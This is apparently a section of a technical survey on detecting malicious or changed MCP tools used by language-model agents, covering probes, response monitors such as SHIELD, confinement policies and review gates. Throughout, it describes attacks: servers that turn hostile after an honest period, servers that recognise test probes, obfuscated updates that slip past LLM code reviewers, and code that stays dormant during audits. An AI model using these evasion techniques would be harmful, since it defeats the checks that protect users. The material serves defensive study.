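Other inputs are useful because a small change to the tool can greatly change their outputs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) applies this idea to services that run a language model. Its method searches for inputs where even a tiny change to the model can greatly alter the outputs, then compares the distribution of those outputs over time. The paper reports that the method is about as accurate as methods with more access to the model, and costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only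 outputs. Ordinary code has sensitive inputs too. For example, a price that ends in exactly half a cent can reveal a new rounding rule that most prices would not.

### When an unchanged tool gives different answers

Chen and colleagues also tested 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers, repeating the same probes eleven times over eleven weeks. They fixed the version of every server. Seven tools nevertheless moved away from their recorded answers by more than their own initial variation:

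- Three weather tools returned new weather data.
- A tool that recommends pages of Amazon Web Services documentation drifted from a distance of 0.10 after one day to 1.00 after 55 days. Two other tools on the same server didn't change at all.
- Three tools worded their error messages differently after the researchers reinstalled the same server versions. The servers' software kit allowed a range of versions for one of its libraries.

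None of this is evidence of malice. A hash that covered the dependencies would probably have caught the change behind the three reworded tools, but not the changes in the other four, because their installed files were the same. The sample is small and covers only free, read-only tools from reputable publishers.

The client would also have missed some of these changes. When the researchers applied the exact test with up to 32 probes to the final set of answers, it refused only three of the seven tools. Three of the other four had just one recorded probe, so they couldn't fail the test.

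Live data can change much more often than this. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) repeated recorded calls on live servers, and only 33% of the 938 completed calls gave identical results. Almost all the others still worked but returned something different. For developer tools, 90% of results were identical, compared with 19–25% for searches of scholarly and government sources. A client that required identical results would reject most of those search tools, even if nobody had changed their code.

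Tolerant comparison is more useful for such tools. When Chen and colleagues randomly altered one value in five, exact comparison picked the genuine tool out of five candidates 64% of the time, compared with 93% for tolerant comparison. When they added ten constantly changing fields that the cleaning step didn't recognise, exact comparison fell to 8% and tolerant comparison stayed at 95%.

The client can choose between exact and tolerant comparison by repeating every probe at approval. If the answers are identical, it can use exact comparison, which needs fewer probes. If they vary, it can use tolerant comparison or limit the probes to stable facts, such as past exchange rates. But tolerant comparison doesn't work for a very noisy tool. One weather tool varied so much that its threshold was above 1, and a replacement that altered every answer always passed.

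Tolerant comparison can also give little weight to small changes in long answers. When a tool returned 40 records with one wrong field in one record, the tolerant distance was 0.002.

Neither comparison distinguishes a harmful change from a harmless one. In the test with rules fixed in advance, the client refused all 16 tools whose error messages were reworded to simulate a developer's edit. Someone has to review such a change and record new answers before the client can accept the tool again.

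### Keeping the probes secret

A malicious server that recognises the probes can return the recorded answers to them and wrong answers to everything else. Suppose it answers correctly on a fraction ρ of all possible inputs. The probability that it answers all *m* random probes correctly is ρ^m. For ρ = 0.9 and 16 probes this is about 19%, so the client detects the change about 81% of the time. If the client always sends the same probes and the attacker knows them, the client never detects the change.

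Picking a secret subset of the recorded probes hides which ones will be sent next. But the provider of a remote tool received all of them during the recording. If it kept a log, it could later answer exactly those inputs correctly. ProbeID's guarantees don't cover an attacker who learns the probes and adapts. For remote tools, secrecy therefore protects better against an outsider who takes over the server without its logs than against the provider.

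The client could instead use new inputs each time, but then it would have no recorded answers to compare against. It could check exchange rates against a second service, though few tools have such a convenient substitute.

*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no recorded responses. A language model generates test calls from a tool's description, then judges whether the responses fit that description. This can work at first approval, when ProbeID doesn't help. If a tool is already harmful then, ProbeID records the harmful behaviour as the standard for later checks.

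However, MCPShield marks its test calls as mock calls, and a server that can read this mark can behave well whenever it is present. A judge given only the tool's description is also unlikely to notice a plausible but wrong exchange rate. Zhou and colleagues report that MCPShield stopped 95.3% of attacks on average, compared with 10.1% for agents without it. MCPShield also isolates tools while they run and reviews their past calls, so that figure doesn't show how well the test calls work alone.

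### Probing tools that act on the world

Every probe is a real call. Sending 32 probes to `get_exchange_rate` does no harm, but sending 32 to `send_email` sends 32 emails.

Tools that store data cause another problem, because earlier calls can affect later answers. Chen and colleagues tested a counter that added one at every call. Its total kept rising, so even the genuine counter never matched its record, and the client always abstained. They solved this by starting a fresh copy of the tool for each round of probes. They also used fresh copies to catch an altered data store that silently ignored updates to existing entries.

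For a local tool that acts on an outside service, the client can replace the service with a *recorder*, a program that accepts the tool's requests and saves them without carrying them out. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) reports such a test on GitHub's MCP server. The researchers asked the server to create a code repository, specifying only its name. The recorded requests showed that version 1.3.0 asked for a public repository and version 1.4.0 for a private one.

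A recorder would also have exposed postmark-mcp, because the extra recipient was in the request it sent to Postmark, not in its response to the client. A recorder could still miss other attacks, such as harmful code that runs only after a certain date. Catching those requires watching the tool during real use.

The client can't put a recorder between a remote `send_email` tool and the mail system, because the provider's server makes that connection. The safest option is a test account that sends only to mailboxes the tester controls. The tester can then compare the confirmation and the delivered message with earlier ones. This could reveal altered text or an added visible recipient, but not a blind copy to a stranger or a copy kept on the provider's server. The provider also knows which account makes each call, so a dishonest provider could handle the test account's mail correctly and copy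 only the real user's.

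## Watching what a tool does while it runs

Probes are test calls that the client makes up, and a dishonest provider may recognise them. The client can also watch the calls the agent makes for its work. An attacker wants to interfere with these calls, so a dishonest provider gains nothing by making its tool behave well only during tests.

The client can always watch a tool's responses. For a local tool, it can also watch which files the tool reads, which addresses it contacts and which commands it runs. The client compares these observations with a behavioural baseline.

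*Confinement* is an alternative approach in which someone states in advance which effects a tool may have, and the operating system blocks the rest. It does not require a record of the tool's normal behaviour.

### Learning what normal responses look like

Rostamzadeh and colleagues built a benchmark, TrustShiftProbe, in which a server passes on results unchanged for *N* calls and then starts altering them. The tool's definition never changes, so its hash would match throughout.

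The benchmark has 360 tasks in finance, navigation, web browsing and code repositories. Each allows up to 15 tool calls, and the turning point varies. Six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did the tasks. The tasks only retrieve information, so none involves an irreversible action such as sending an email.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent's final answer adopted what the server had falsified. They left out sessions in which the agent never received an altered response. Without a defence, 69.5% of attacks succeeded on average, ranging from 60.2% against GPT-5 to 74.1% against GPT-4.1.

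The paper attributes this success to the honest period, which it suggests makes agents less sceptical. But it reports no runs in which the server was hostile from the first call, so agents may believe whatever a tool returns, even without an honest period.

#### How SHIELD compares responses

Their defence, SHIELD, sits between the server and the agent. It learns from the responses in the honest period and checks later ones in three tiers:

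1. **Structure.** SHIELD looks for suspicious field names from a fixed list, an empty result where earlier ones had content, fields that have gone blank, and answers that leave out the item the agent asked about.
2. **Statistics.** It looks for numbers far outside their earlier range, fields that have appeared or disappeared, an unusual number of records, and odd timing.
3. **Meaning.** A language model compares the response with an honest one from earlier in the session, the agent's task and the item it asked about.

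If any tier raises a serious enough warning, SHIELD withholds the response and gives the agent an error message. The first two tiers take milliseconds and use no language model.

SHIELD checks numbers using the interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the earlier values. Suppose the middle half of the euro–yen rates in a session lay between 171.8 and 172.2, a range of 0.4. If SHIELD allowed deviations of up to three times that range (the paper doesn't give the multiple), a rate of 180 would trigger a warning. A rate of 172.9 would pass, and if the true rate were 172.0, the yen value of 500 euros would be 450 yen too high.

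#### Which attacks SHIELD stopped

SHIELD reduced the mean attack success rate from 69.5% to 42.7%. The main results use warnings from the first two tiers, at the middle of three sensitivity settings. The figures in the table without a decimal are simple averages over the six models.

| What the server does after it turns | Success without SHIELD | Success with SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Returns nothing, or fails | 99% | 99% |
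| Leaves out restrictions that full authorisation would have supplied | 94.3% | 40.0% |
| Removes warnings about how to handle the data | 90.8% | 43.1% |
| Returns real data about the wrong item | 90.6% | 74.0% |
| Reverses the meaning of a result | 87.9% | 38.3% |
| Shifts values gradually | 77.1% | 40.5% |
| Cuts data short, as if an upstream service had failed | 53% | 37% |
| Tries to collect secrets in pieces over several calls | 24% | 12% |
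| Tries to obtain secrets in a single step | 9% | 7% |

SHIELD works best when an attack changes the form of a response or pushes a value out of its usual range. An attack that returns real data about the wrong item does neither. For example, if `get_exchange_rate` returned the dollar–yen rate labelled as the euro–yen rate, every field would be present and the number could look plausible.

SHIELD can detect a denial of service but can't prevent it. It has no other source for the data the server has stopped supplying, so the agent still can't finish its task. Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that any monitor that observes only one server has this limit, and that overcoming it would take a second server or another trusted source. Detection still has some value, because the agent can stop and report which server failed instead of retrying.

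They also conclude that attacks on accuracy succeed while attempts to extract secrets mostly fail. This holds for the last two rows of the table, where the models often refused to act on instructions hidden in a response. It doesn't hold where the server removed restrictions or warnings, because agents then passed on private information they had no instruction to withhold.

Results also depended on the subject of the task. The attack success rate fell from 70.6% to 26.8% in web browsing, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% in code repositories. Repository tools return long responses with many fields, which vary more even when the server is benign.

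#### False alarms

SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest responses on average, ranging from 1.0% to 15.5% across the nine sets of tasks. Rostamzadeh and colleagues call this rate low, but if false alarms were independent, an agent that made ten calls to an honest server would have a 55% chance (1 − 0.923¹⁰) of losing at least one good response.

The results may also somewhat overstate SHIELD's performance, because knowledge of these same attacks informed the first tier's list of suspicious names. SHIELD is probably most useful for raising warnings that another check must confirm, with automatic blocking only in the clearest cases.

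### When the baseline itself moves

A monitor that learns its baseline from early calls depends on the server behaving honestly during those calls. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that a server that is hostile from the start can corrupt the baseline, but it also has to get through the initial review. If it behaves well to pass the review, the monitor learns an honest baseline and can use it to detect the server's later hostile behaviour.

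This argument assumes that the monitor keeps its record between sessions, but SHIELD learns a new baseline in each one. If the provider of `send_email` deployed harmful code overnight, SHIELD would learn the new code's responses as normal in the next morning's session. The benchmark doesn't test this because its servers always become malicious in the middle of a session.

Storing baselines between sessions would close this gap. Metere proposes that a monitor index its baseline of each tool's definition by the server's verified identity and the tool's name, starting from the first observation after approval. Baselines of responses could use the same index. The verified identity prevents an impostor with the same tool name from inheriting a good record.

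A stored baseline eventually has to be updated, because legitimate tools change too. In the eleven-week test by Chen and colleagues, one more tool stopped matching its recorded answers after 69 days. The tool lists the folders a server may access, and its answer changed because something had changed on the researchers' computer, although the server was the same.

An attacker can move a self-updating baseline in small steps, as with the similarity threshold for code. Suppose the client accepts any euro–yen rate within 1% of the previous day's and then stores it for the next comparison. If the true rate stayed constant, a server that raised its answer by 0.5% a day would pass every time and be about 10% too high after 20 days. Comparing each answer with the rate recorded at approval would reveal the change within three days. But the true rate also moves by more than 1% over time, so that fixed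 reference would soon raise false alarms.

The gradual attack in TrustShiftProbe had at most 15 calls, so it had to progress fairly quickly. Rostamzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a slower attacker could keep each step below SHIELD's threshold, and they leave measuring this to future work. A baseline built from past exchange rates avoids this problem because it can stay fixed.

### Watching files, addresses and commands

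A program can't open a file, connect to an address or start another program without going through the operating system. A monitor at that level can record these actions regardless of the program's code or the response it returns.

Kan and colleagues, whose harmful updates succeeded in practically every task, used this kind of monitoring in the most successful of their three defences. They adapted an earlier system, SkillDetonate, to test a new version of a tool before use:

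1. Start the new version in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the user's real files.
2. Have an agent use it for an ordinary task.
3. Record what the tool does and where any sensitive data goes.
4. Raise an alert if it does anything outside its declared function.

Kan and colleagues ran 30 audits of malicious versions and 30 of the harmless original. All of the first group raised an alert, and none of the second did. The 30 audits of malicious versions were repeated runs of three attacks, each tested in readable code and in code that a commercial tool had scrambled to hide how it works.

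Scrambling made little difference to the audit, but it cut the share of harmful updates rejected by the automated source code reviewer from 98.3% to 6.7%.

The perfect score is partly due to the choice of tool. A program that tidies up text doesn't need to connect to a network or open other files, so either action is suspicious. `get_exchange_rate` has to contact an outside service, so an audit would have to distinguish that connection from a harmful one. This kind of audit also can't detect behaviour that doesn't occur under the test conditions.

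In a separate test with long documents, each of 12 audits took about 113 seconds and cost about $0.007 in model fees. That is 6.3 times as long as source code review took in an earlier measurement, and 1.5 times the price. For an agent that receives 1,000 updates a year, auditing every update would take 31 hours and cost $7. This is practical once per update, but not before each call, because the agent would wait almost two minutes every time. Kan and colleagues are more concerned about the cost of repeating each audit under many different conditions.

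*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities (2026)* also found that monitoring caught what code analysis missed. Run-time analysis flagged all nine servers in a deliberately vulnerable collection, while code analysis flagged only two because the analyser couldn't yet process JavaScript, the language of the other seven. The collection included no safe servers, so the test can't show how often run-time analysis would flag one.

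#### An effects baseline for the currency tool

Audits happen before use. A client can also record a tool's effects while the user trusts it and compare them with its effects in real use. For `get_exchange_rate`, the record might look like this:

| Kind of effect | Normal behaviour | Examples that would raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Files read | Its own package, the Python libraries, the system's trusted certificates | Saved passwords; the user's documents |
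| Files written | A small store of past rates | The agent's settings; any other file |
| Addresses contacted | The rates service | Any other address |
| Data sent | Less than a kilobyte per call | Hundreds of kilobytes |
| Programs started | None | Any program |

To build this record, the client would run the tool with typical inputs, including past dates and invalid currency codes. It would then remove details that change harmlessly. For example, it should store the rates service's domain name instead of its IP address, which may change when the service moves to another machine. The connection is normally encrypted, so a monitor outside the tool can see where data goes and how much is sent, but not what it contains.

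A short recording period can miss rare but harmless behaviour. If the tool contacts a backup service in one call out of 100, a recording of 50 calls has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of missing it. The first use of the backup service after that would raise a false alarm.

Watching real calls can catch behaviour that no trial run produced. But if the monitor only records what happens, a tool may have already sent a password file off the machine by the time anyone reads the alert. To prevent that, the monitor has to block unfamiliar actions before the tool completes them, so every false alarm interrupts the agent's work.

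Zhou and colleagues tested MCPShield, which combines such monitoring with its test calls, against rug pulls. Agents without it stopped none of the attacks, while agents with it stopped an average of 79% to 97.5%, depending on the language model. These results don't separate the effect of the monitoring from that of the test calls.

#### Why this doesn't work for a remote tool

None of this monitoring is available for `send_email`, which runs on the provider's computers. Zhou and colleagues note that tracing a tool's actions is typically feasible only when the user hosts the server. A provider could send its own activity log, but a dishonest provider could leave out the harmful entries.

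The client could still apply a monitor like SHIELD to the responses, but a confirmation that an email was sent contains very little to compare.

### Stating the permitted effects in advance

The table of normal behaviour could also serve as a set of rules. Under confinement, the operating system would enforce a policy like this one from the tool's first call:

```yaml
tool: get_exchange_rate
read:    [own package, Python libraries, trusted certificates]
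write:   [own store of past rates]
connect: [rates.example.org]
run:     []
```

The policy would block an update that tried to read saved passwords, even if nobody had noticed the update. It doesn't depend on the tool having behaved safely at first, so it also limits a tool that was malicious when the user approved it. Gradual changes in the tool's behaviour can't loosen the policy, because it changes only when someone edits it.

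*AgentBound (2025)* describes a system of this kind for MCP servers. Each server has a manifest that lists the access it needs. The user consents to the list, and the server then runs in a sandbox that allows nothing else. In one example, a file server can only read a project's code and a web server can only contact a documentation site. If an attacker tricks the agent into trying to send the code to the attacker's site, the attempt fails because neither server can reach that site.

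Under the proposal, servers would come with manifests, so users would not have to write them. But a malicious developer can request more access than the tool needs, and a hurried user may approve it. A later version could also come with a broader manifest, so the client should pin the manifest too.

#### Tool integrity as a goal

Ideally, confinement would achieve what *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls *tool integrity*, meaning that every component involved in an action stays within its declared interface and documented behaviour. This requires the system to prevent hidden side effects, such as reading unrelated files, contacting addresses the tool doesn't advertise, changing stored data outside its documented scope, or running extra commands.

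This is stricter than requiring a matching hash or a valid signature, because it concerns what the code does. It also depends heavily on the documentation. The description of `get_exchange_rate` doesn't mention a rates service or a store of past rates, so someone has to work out which effects it implies. A tool with a documented harmful effect would still satisfy the definition.

Qu and colleagues reviewed the designs of 11 existing defences, without testing the systems, and judged that none fully provides tool integrity. Six were designed for agents with trustworthy tools and don't address tool integrity. The other five protect OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with many third-party add-ons, and partly provide it.

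#### Comparing declared and observed effects

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses explicit logical rules to compare what a tool declares with what it does. It collects four kinds of evidence about a tool: its description, its requests to the operating system, its effects in trial runs with simulated services, and its source code. It then converts this evidence into simple facts, such as "has network access", and applies the rules to them. A rule could, for example, reject any tool that both runs commands and contacts the network.

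The test used eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones, whose descriptions gave no sign of the harm. The table shows how many tools the rules rejected as each kind of evidence was added to the earlier ones.

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Adding operating-system requests | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Adding effects in trial runs | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
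| Adding source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

With descriptions alone, the rules did no better than chance. With observed behaviour, they no longer rejected harmless tools. Source code exposed another malicious tool, but it also showed that some harmless tools, such as a program for controlling a terminal, had powerful functions, and the rules rejected two of these tools.

ToolGuardian can also admit a tool with restrictions, and it restricted every harmless tool it admitted. The zeros in the table don't reflect this. Even the weather tool, which like `get_exchange_rate` only looks up information from an outside service, got restricted access. With 16 tools, one different decision changes the accuracy by about six percentage points, so the exact scores mean little.

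ToolGuardian's second stage checks each call against the current task. Network access is reasonable for a weather query but may be dangerous just after the agent has read private records. In one example, a database tool and a GitHub tool are each acceptable alone, but the rules block the agent from copying database records into a GitHub project.

The rules gave the right decision in all 20 test scenarios. Ravindran and Deochake caution that they designed the rules and the scenarios together, so the result shows mainly that the software follows its policy. When they removed the rules about combinations from a simpler version of the software, it wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step scenarios. Applying the rules took negligible time compared with collecting the evidence. The greater effort went into writing the rules, adding exceptions for legitimate tools and checking the results.

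### Choosing between a learned norm and a fixed policy

Confinement suits tools with a narrow job. The policy for `get_exchange_rate` is five lines long, and a violation very likely means a fault or an attack. Policies are much harder to write for administrative tools. A server that manages a firewall needs powerful access, so a policy that lets it work also allows serious harm.

A learned baseline can be more specific than a policy. If an administrative tool normally changes two firewall rules a day and one morning changes 200, a monitor can flag that even though the policy permits each change. But a learned baseline also causes more false alarms, and it may drift or have been wrong from the beginning.

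The two approaches can share the same record. A client could draft a policy from the effects it observed, and a person could then remove anything the tool doesn't need. That person has to read the draft carefully, because if the tool was already malicious during the recording, the draft will include the attacker's address.

Kan and colleagues recommend confining tools as well as using hashes and signatures. In their main experiment, a policy that blocked the text cleaner from accessing the network or other files would have stopped all three attacks, including any that a reviewer had failed to recognise.

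### Harm within the permitted effects

Confinement stops a tool from reaching a forbidden address, but it doesn't control what the tool sends to a permitted one. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* with a tool that extracts text from documents by sending them to an outside service. The malicious version kept material from earlier calls and included it in a later request to the same service, which wasn't authorised to see it.

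They ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits the files, programs and addresses a server can use. The defence blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted address in every trial but never stopped the leak through the permitted service. Aun and colleagues generated 91 attack variants. A list of permitted addresses stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's address and none of the 20 that used a permitted one. The split reflects how the researchers built the test, so it doesn't show how common each kind of attack is.

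A learned baseline would have the same problem, because the tool contacts its usual address. A monitor might detect a larger request, but documents normally vary in size.

Aun and colleagues propose limiting the data each tool receives. Their system starts each tool in a clean process that never holds user data. For every call, it makes one or more fresh copies of that process, gives each copy only the data that its destination may see, and deletes the copies afterwards. Malicious code can still run, but it has no forbidden data to send. The researchers detected no unauthorised disclosure in 153 attack runs, while the alternatives they tested disclosed data in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Calls that needed only one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. The user's organisation must label its data and decide which destinations may see what, which could be a lot of work.

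This matters little for `get_exchange_rate`, which receives only two currency codes and perhaps a date. If a policy keeps it away from the user's files, it has almost nothing to leak. It can still return a wrong rate, which only a check on the responses can catch. Confinement and an effects baseline would both miss the error, because returning a wrong number involves no unusual file, address or command.

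The most widely reported real attack would also have passed these checks. A tool that sends email through Postmark has to contact Postmark and give it the full message. Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp did only that, with one extra recipient in the request. A policy limited to files, network addresses and commands would have allowed it, and a baseline of the same effects would have shown no change. Limiting the tool's data wouldn't have helped either, because Postmark was entitled to see the email, and Aun and colleagues exclude harmful commands to a permitted destination from their system's scope. A check on the user's machine could have stopped the attack only by reading the outgoing request and comparing its recipients with those the agent had specified.

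## Combining the checks and handling a mismatch

A client needs several checks because a hash doesn't show whether `send_email` keeps copies of the mail, and confinement doesn't show whether `get_exchange_rate` returns the right number. It also needs rules for what happens when a check fails. A *gate* is a program between the agent and its tools that runs the checks and allows or blocks each call.

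### When each check can run

The slowest checks take more than 100,000 times as long as the fastest, so the gate can't run them all equally often.

| When | What the gate does | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Before every call | Compares hashes, checks the arguments, enforces permissions | 0.5 to 8 milliseconds |
| On reconnection | Compares the definitions, the address and the launch command; hashes a local tool's files | About 1 millisecond for definitions, longer for files |
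| On any change | Verifies the signature, has the code reviewed, audits the new version in isolation | Under 1 millisecond for a signature, 18 seconds for automated review, 113 seconds for an audit |
| On a schedule | Sends probes; updates the list of revoked keys | 0.7 seconds to 4 minutes for a full set of probes |

These times come from separate studies on different machines, so only the large differences are meaningful. The 8-millisecond figure comes from *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), which reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls. Its gate scans each call's arguments for signs of attack, such as a destructive command hidden in a database query, but doesn't check whether the tool has changed.

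Suppose an organisation's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day. A check that takes 8.3 milliseconds would add 83 seconds of waiting a day. Automated code review before every call would add 50 hours, and an isolated audit would add 313 hours and about $70 in model fees. Sending 32 probes before every call would add 320,000 calls a day.

If the hash matches, the last review still applies and repeating it would achieve very little, so the slow checks only have to run once per version. Verifying a signature is fast enough to repeat, but for unchanged data the result can differ only if the key has expired or been revoked.

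The gate should send probes on a schedule because a remote provider can change its code without giving the client any sign. If the gate sends probes once a day, a changed tool can stay in use for up to a day even if the probes can detect the change.

"Reconnection" has been a less precise term since the July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions, so the gate should compare definitions whenever it fetches the tool list and hash a local tool's files whenever it starts the server. It should also keep its records of tools that disappear. Bharti counted 778 times that a server disappeared from the public registry and came back, 43 of them with a changed entry. Most were probably brief outages, but a gate that had deleted its record would have treated a changed server as new.

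### Which changes each check detects

The table assumes that the publisher signs both the definition and the package. A dash means that the user can't run the check.

| Change | Definition hash | Code and dependency hash | Publisher's signature | Probes | Confinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Local tool** | | | | | |
| Publisher adds instructions to the description | Yes | Usually | No | No | No |
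| Publisher releases harmful code | No | Yes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Thief without the signing key releases harmful code | No | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| A dependency changes version | No | Yes | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| The outside service returns wrong data | No | No | No | Sometimes | No |
| **Remote tool** | | | | | |
| Provider adds instructions to the description | Yes | – | No | No | – |
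| Provider deploys harmful code | No | – | No | Sometimes | – |
| A new operator takes over the address | No | – | Sometimes | Sometimes | – |

A hash of a local tool's code and dependencies detects every change to the installed files, but someone still has to judge whether the change is acceptable. For a remote tool, the checks are certain to detect only changes to the definition.

Code review and isolated audits aren't in the table because they are used to assess a new version after another check has detected it. They can also catch a tool that was harmful from the start, which comparing it with an earlier state can't do.

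### One call by each tool

Suppose the user again asks the agent to email a colleague the yen value of 500 euros. When the model requests `get_exchange_rate`, the gate goes through these steps:

1. It finds the tool's approval record.
2. It confirms that the definition the model read has the approved hash.
3. It confirms that it is still connected to the process it started, whose files it hashed at launch.
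4. It checks that EUR and JPY fit the approved input schema.
5. It sends the call, while the operating system limits the tool to its own files and the rates service.
6. It checks that the response has the usual form and a plausible rate, then passes it to the model.

If the rates service returns a rate that is wrong by 1%, the call passes all six steps. Scheduled probes with past dates might reveal the error, but only after the colleague has received the email.

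For `send_email`, the gate can compare the definition and the address, but it has no files to hash and no process to confine. It can check the arguments more strictly, making sure that the recipient is the colleague the user named and that the message contains only what the task requires. Nobody can recall the email once it is sent, so the gate might also ask the user to confirm any recipient the agent hasn't written to before.

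If the provider began copying mail overnight, this call would still pass the checks. The most useful protection for `send_email` is therefore to limit what the agent may send through it.

### When a call waits for approval

A tool can change while a call to it waits for someone's approval. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* reports a test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an invented tool. The model left the recipient out of its calls because the tool's definition gave a safe default. An update changed that default before the calls were approved, and all 12 went to the new recipient, although their text had not changed.

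The gate can prevent this by repeating the hash comparison after the person consents, just before it sends the call. If anything has changed, it should discard the call and let the model write a new one from the current definition. The model can also set values explicitly instead of relying on defaults. In the study's tests with GitHub's server, whose two versions had different defaults, a call that set the repository to private created a private repository with both versions.

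### How many changes to expect

The time a team spends on reviews depends on how often its tools change. Bharti's study gives the best estimate so far of how often registry entries change. He used 120 copies of the public MCP registry, taken over 89 days from April to July 2026, as the registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966.

On average, 11.9% of servers changed some part of their registry record within 30 days. For a team with 40 servers, that is about five a month. Three separate 30-day periods gave similar results, between 11.4% and 12.3%.

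A small group of servers changes again and again, so compounding the daily rate overestimates how many servers change in a month. On a typical day, 1.47% of servers changed. Compounding that rate over 30 days, as if each day's changes affected a new random set of servers, gives 1 − 0.9853³⁰, or about 36%. For 40 servers, that would be 14 instead of five.

The daily rate is still useful for estimating the number of changes. At 1.47% a day, a team with 40 servers should expect about 18 changes over 30 days, from about five of the servers. The team can do fewer reviews if it waits and reviews several changes to one server together.

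These figures describe registry records, not live tool definitions or code, so the actual number of changes could be higher. A new version number also changes the record, even if the tool's definition stays the same.

#### Why past changes are a poor guide

Rechecking only the servers that changed most in the past would save work but miss many later changes. The top 5% in Bharti's ranking left out about four in five of the existing servers whose descriptions later changed.

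Servers that have changed their description before are more likely to change it again. Among servers present from the start, 13.8% of those that changed their description in the first half of the study changed it again in the second, compared with 2.8% of the others. But very few servers had changed before. If 50 out of 1,000 servers had an earlier change, then at these rates about seven of them would change again, and about 27 of the other 950 would change for the first time. Checking only the 50 would find about seven of the 34 changes, or about 20%.

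The ranking also can't include servers that don't exist yet. About half of the servers that changed their description in the later period had joined the registry after Bharti made the ranking, so it identified only about 10% of all the servers that changed their description in that period. New servers change more often. In a group he could follow for ten weeks, the rate of changes of any kind fell by about two thirds between the first week and the tenth.

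Bharti recommends a new review whenever a description's hash changes, plus regular reviews of the whole catalogue. Reviewing 19,000 servers weekly means about 2,700 reviews a day, which is a lot for a registry operator. A team with 40 servers would have only about six a day.

#### Changes to the tools themselves

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 9,273 versions of 515 server packages and found that 54.6% of the tools in the first versions had changed by the latest ones. Developers had modified 32.5% of those tools and withdrawn 22.1%. The packages' histories vary in length, so these percentages don't give a monthly rate, but they suggest that an approval of a tool's definition often won't stay valid for the life of the server.

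Remote servers were also unreliable. Of 1,869 servers on the hosting platform Smithery, 72.7% worked in the first week of monitoring and 52.0% in the twelfth. Broken servers will probably be far more common than malicious ones, so the gate's records should distinguish "could not check" from "checked and found a difference". The gate should block the call in either case.

Benign changes can also affect the agent's work. Liu and colleagues had a language model make five rounds of realistic updates to 123 servers, then ran agents on the original and updated versions. The average task score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10 for GPT-5.4 and from 7.22 to 6.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one case, a train-ticket tool's new description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent then searched only two stations instead of all the stations in both cities, and its score fell to 5.

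That edit contained no attack, and a security reviewer would probably have approved it. It is a good reason not to treat the rewording of a description as a cosmetic change.

### The false-alarm problem

Checks that run before every call need a very low false-alarm rate. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless calls and the agents make 10,000 calls a day, it raises 10 false alarms a day, or 300 in 30 days. If there is one real attack in that time and the monitor catches it, only one alarm in 301 is real. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 25 hours, and the reviewer would probably stop reading carefully long before the end.

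Both rates are invented for the example, and 0.1% may be optimistic. Yuan and colleagues' gate wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%, which would mean 3,600 false alarms a month in the example. All six were ordinary database queries with an "or" condition. An exception for the database tool would remove them, so it helps to group alarms by cause before anyone reviews them individually.

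A hash comparison raises an alarm only when a tool has changed, so the number of alarms depends on the number of changes, not the number of calls. With 40 servers, that might mean 18 alarms a month instead of 300.

The gate could also alert someone only when two monitors flag the same call. If each wrongly flags 0.1% of calls and their errors are independent, both will flag a harmless call about once in a million calls, or 0.3 times a month. In practice, the same legitimate update may set off both monitors, and the gate would miss any attack that only one of them detects.

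Kraishan checked his source-code scanner's warnings by hand and found that 93% of those about dependencies without a fixed version were correct, compared with 17% of those about command injection (where an attacker can get a server to run commands). He therefore recommends letting the more reliable types of warning stop a release automatically, and confirming the others with a further test before a person sees them.

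### Automated review of updates

Automated review could reduce the work for people, but it depends heavily on readable code. In the test by Kan and colleagues, a language model rejected 98.3% of malicious updates before their code was scrambled and 6.7% afterwards. With scrambled code, the attack succeeded in 85.0% of tasks, even though only updates the model had approved could run.

In 60 reviews of each kind, the model rejected the readable malicious updates 59 times and the scrambled ones four times. These were repeated reviews of just three attacks on one small program, so the exact rejection rates are less certain than they look. The model also accepted all 100 readable harmless versions, but it rejected seven of the 100 scrambled harmless versions and reached no decision on two.

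Two other scanners did worse at separating harmful updates from harmless ones. Each examined three malicious packages and 20 harmless ones, all in both readable and scrambled form. SkillFortify rejected every readable package and accepted every scrambled one, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector did the opposite. In this test, both scanners' verdicts depended on whether the code was scrambled, not on what it did.

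A reviewer can also miss harmful code because it receives only part of the program. The language model rejected readable malicious code in 14 of 15 reviews when it had the full source, but in none when it had a 2,000-character extract that left out the harmful part. The gate should therefore record how much of the code the reviewer read, and treat anything unread or unreadable as unreviewed.

#### Adding an isolated audit

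An isolated audit can catch scrambled code because it observes what the program does. Kan and colleagues also made a variant that stayed inactive in their test environment. It passed all ten audits, then did harm in all ten ordinary runs. The code reviewer rejected the readable form of this variant but accepted the scrambled form.

When the code is readable, review and audit can each catch what the other misses. Scrambled code that stays inactive during testing can get past both. A team could refuse all scrambled code, but this would also exclude honest developers who scramble their code to prevent copying. If the team accepts such code, it has to rely on confinement to limit any damage.

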